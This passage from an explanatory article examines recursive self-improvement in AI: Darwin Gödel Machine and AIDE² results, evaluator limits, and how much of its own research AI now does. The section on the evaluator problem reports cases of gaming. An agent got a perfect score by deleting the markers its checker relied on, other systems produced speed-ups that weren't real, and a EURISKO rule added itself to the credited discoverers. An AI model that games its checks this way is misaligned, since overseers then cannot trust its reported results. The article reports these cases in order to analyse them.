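The two percentages show how far that example is from an explosion. Making a step 23% faster cuts its time by about 19%, so to save 1% overall, this step must have taken about 5% of the training time. Eliminating it entirely would have saved only that 5%. Further gains have to come from other parts of the process, and somebody has to find those parts and write a scoring function for each.

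During a search, the language model's weights, the scoring program and the goal all stay the same. AlphaEvolve can find programs that better meet the goal it was given, but it can't change that goal. When scores stop improving, the program may be as good as possible, or the model may have stopped producing useful suggestions, in which case a better search method can help. Chen and colleagues describe LEVI, a system that kept a more varied store of programs and relied less on large, expensive models.

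### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code around a coding agent's language model, including the agent's tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and gives it records of tasks it failed. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the changed version on a set of programming tasks. The archive also keeps agents that score worse than the agents they were made from, because a change that doesn't help now may make a better one possible later.

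After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had started making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them.

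This system comes closer to Good's condition than AlphaEvolve does, because the agent that solves the programming tasks also edits itself. The developers also tested a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It improved less and leveled off sooner, which suggests that better agents made better edits.

But the language model's weights never changed, and people had chosen the tests and the rule for selecting agents. The run ended at 50%, although higher scores were possible on the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly perfect scores in two years. New models therefore raised scores far more than one model did by changing the code around it.

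In July 2026, the company Weco announced a similar system, AIDE². For eight days, one agent rewrote the code of another, which eventually beat a version that engineers had spent two years tuning. In an overview on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhao Zhimin (2026) reports that the run produced seven successive improvements and that the gains carried over to tasks that were new to the system. Good's argument depends on the improved agent also being better at improving agents, which nobody has shown.

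Zhao raises the same objection to OpenAI's "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor 41.7%. The index measures how well a model can contribute to AI research, for instance by debugging a training run. A high score doesn't show that the model's contributions would make the next round of research more productive.

### The evaluator problem

A search needs a score to decide which changes to keep. If the score is fixed, the system can only get better at what the score measures, and it will exploit any errors in the score.

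This happens even without cheating. Suppose 1,000 versions of a program differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds a random error of the same size. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 4.6 points above average. On average, only 2.3 of those points will reflect higher true quality, because picking the highest score also tends to select for lucky errors. A second test with new random errors would reveal the difference.

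Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a search can learn to produce them. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was tasked with stopping agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. A program checked for this by looking for special markers in the agents' output, and one agent got a perfect score by removing them. According to a November 2026 article on Huxiu, AIDE² produced speed-ups that weren't real, and hidden tests prevent such tricks better than instructions not to cheat.

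Letting the system change its own score would remove the fixed ceiling, but the score may drift. In Meta-Rewarding, a language model judges its own answers and also judges those judgements. Zhao reports that this second judge became increasingly biased toward high scores. EURISKO, a much earlier program, had a similar problem around 1981. It gave credit to the rules that had led to its discoveries, and one rule earned credit by adding itself to the list of discoverers.

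Even if the score is accurate, the system may keep improving at a task that is no longer worth doing. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and point out that the loop's own measurements can't reveal it, because they still show improvement.

Several groups are trying to improve the evaluator along with the system it evaluates. Chen and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this solves the problem or only shifts it to judging the evaluator. Their most encouraging example is A-Evolve-Training, which spent several weeks running the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Without human involvement, it proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

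Partway through, the system detected that some changes were pushing its own development score to record highs without improving its results on an external measure. From then on, it used a suspiciously high development score as evidence against a change. This correction is impressive, but it depended on the external measure, which the system couldn't influence. People had also chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

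### Whether AI research is a closed loop

AI research can check its results against something outside the model by measuring how fast a program runs, how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, and how many tests it passes. The speed of a program on a particular chip is also an observation of the physical world. So even if models stall without new input, it doesn't follow that AI can't keep improving AI.

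So even if the claim about stalling is true, it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Likewise, an AI system that kept improving itself using such measurements wouldn't refute the claim.

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Such a score could be accurate and still be the wrong thing to measure. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

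People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. An outside check showed that the agents had solved the problem as set, but only another check, on larger models, could show whether the solution was useful. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

### How much AI research AI now does

A weak form of recursive self-improvement has existed for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. *When AI builds itself* gives figures for how far this has gone at Anthropic and reasons to read them cautiously.

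| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Measures lines of code, not ideas |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
| Average speed-up of a small training program | About 3× in May 2025, 52× in April 2026 | Depends on how much room for improvement the original code left |
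| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | A Claude model judged success |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Covers only cases where the researcher had taken a detour |

On the speed-up test, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Search works best on this kind of task because the goal and the measurement are fixed. The last row is closer to a test of research judgment, and its result depends heavily on which cases were selected. In a separate set of 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

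By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. "Leading" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The next level is full autonomy, where an AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had not reached this level in any area Anthropic measured.

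OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. In mid-August, the company's research agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

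In August, MIT Technology Review made the sceptical case in *AI's recursive self-improvement might not come so quickly after all* (2026). Some of the best evidence for it comes from a study in which agents tried and failed to answer the research questions of two AI papers. The full report on that study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), argues that most of the impressive demonstrations of automated AI research ask an agent to raise a fixed score. The agents in the study did all the engineering without help, so that was not the obstacle. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated the work of agents that chose their own questions higher for correctness than for novelty.

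Anthropic argues that AI progress seldom depends on brilliant ideas. Most of it comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. If people spent nearly all their time choosing directions and Claude did the rest, each person could direct far more research than before. AI research would speed up considerably, but people would still supply the questions and some of the judgement.

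### How much faster progress has become

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this figure and estimates, with low confidence, that AI sped up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that research was significantly faster but probably not twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

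METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined Anthropic's internal data to measure how fast its models were improving, rather than how productive its staff felt. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

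This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. But METR's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details could help others go faster.

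For *r* to be above 1, each generation of models would have to add more to the pace of research than the last one did, after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. A doubling of speed doesn't show this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026) finds that some systems have improved how they produce later improvements, but only in limited settings. It finds no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

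### Computing power and experiment time

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts dominate. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Speeding up one part of a process can't make the whole process take less time than the remaining parts, a limit known in computer design as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, eight for thinking and coding and two for waiting while a model trains. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the cycle takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the cycle would still take two days.

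At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Agents at the company spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The company could remove that delay by letting the agents proceed without people, though it would lose some control over them. That still wouldn't remove the time a training run takes.

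Experiment time also limits how fast an explosion could be. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if every round needs at least one month of training, at most 12 rounds fit into a year.

Whether computing power is a hard limit depends on how well research labor can replace it. Chen and colleagues describe an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure this with data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, research labor could substitute for computing power, so better AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced training runs, the two were complements, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what additional researchers could contribute.

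AI researchers could ease the shortage by choosing experiments better or by finding training methods that need less computing. They could also run more of their experiments on small models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as the Claude agents' safety result shows.

Data could be another limit. AI research is one of the easiest fields to generate practice problems for automatically, because programs can check many of the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an optimistic forecast in which AI automates this research first and then learns other fields mostly from synthetic data. Even then, the AI would need a small amount of human data or real-world use to confirm that its new learning method works.
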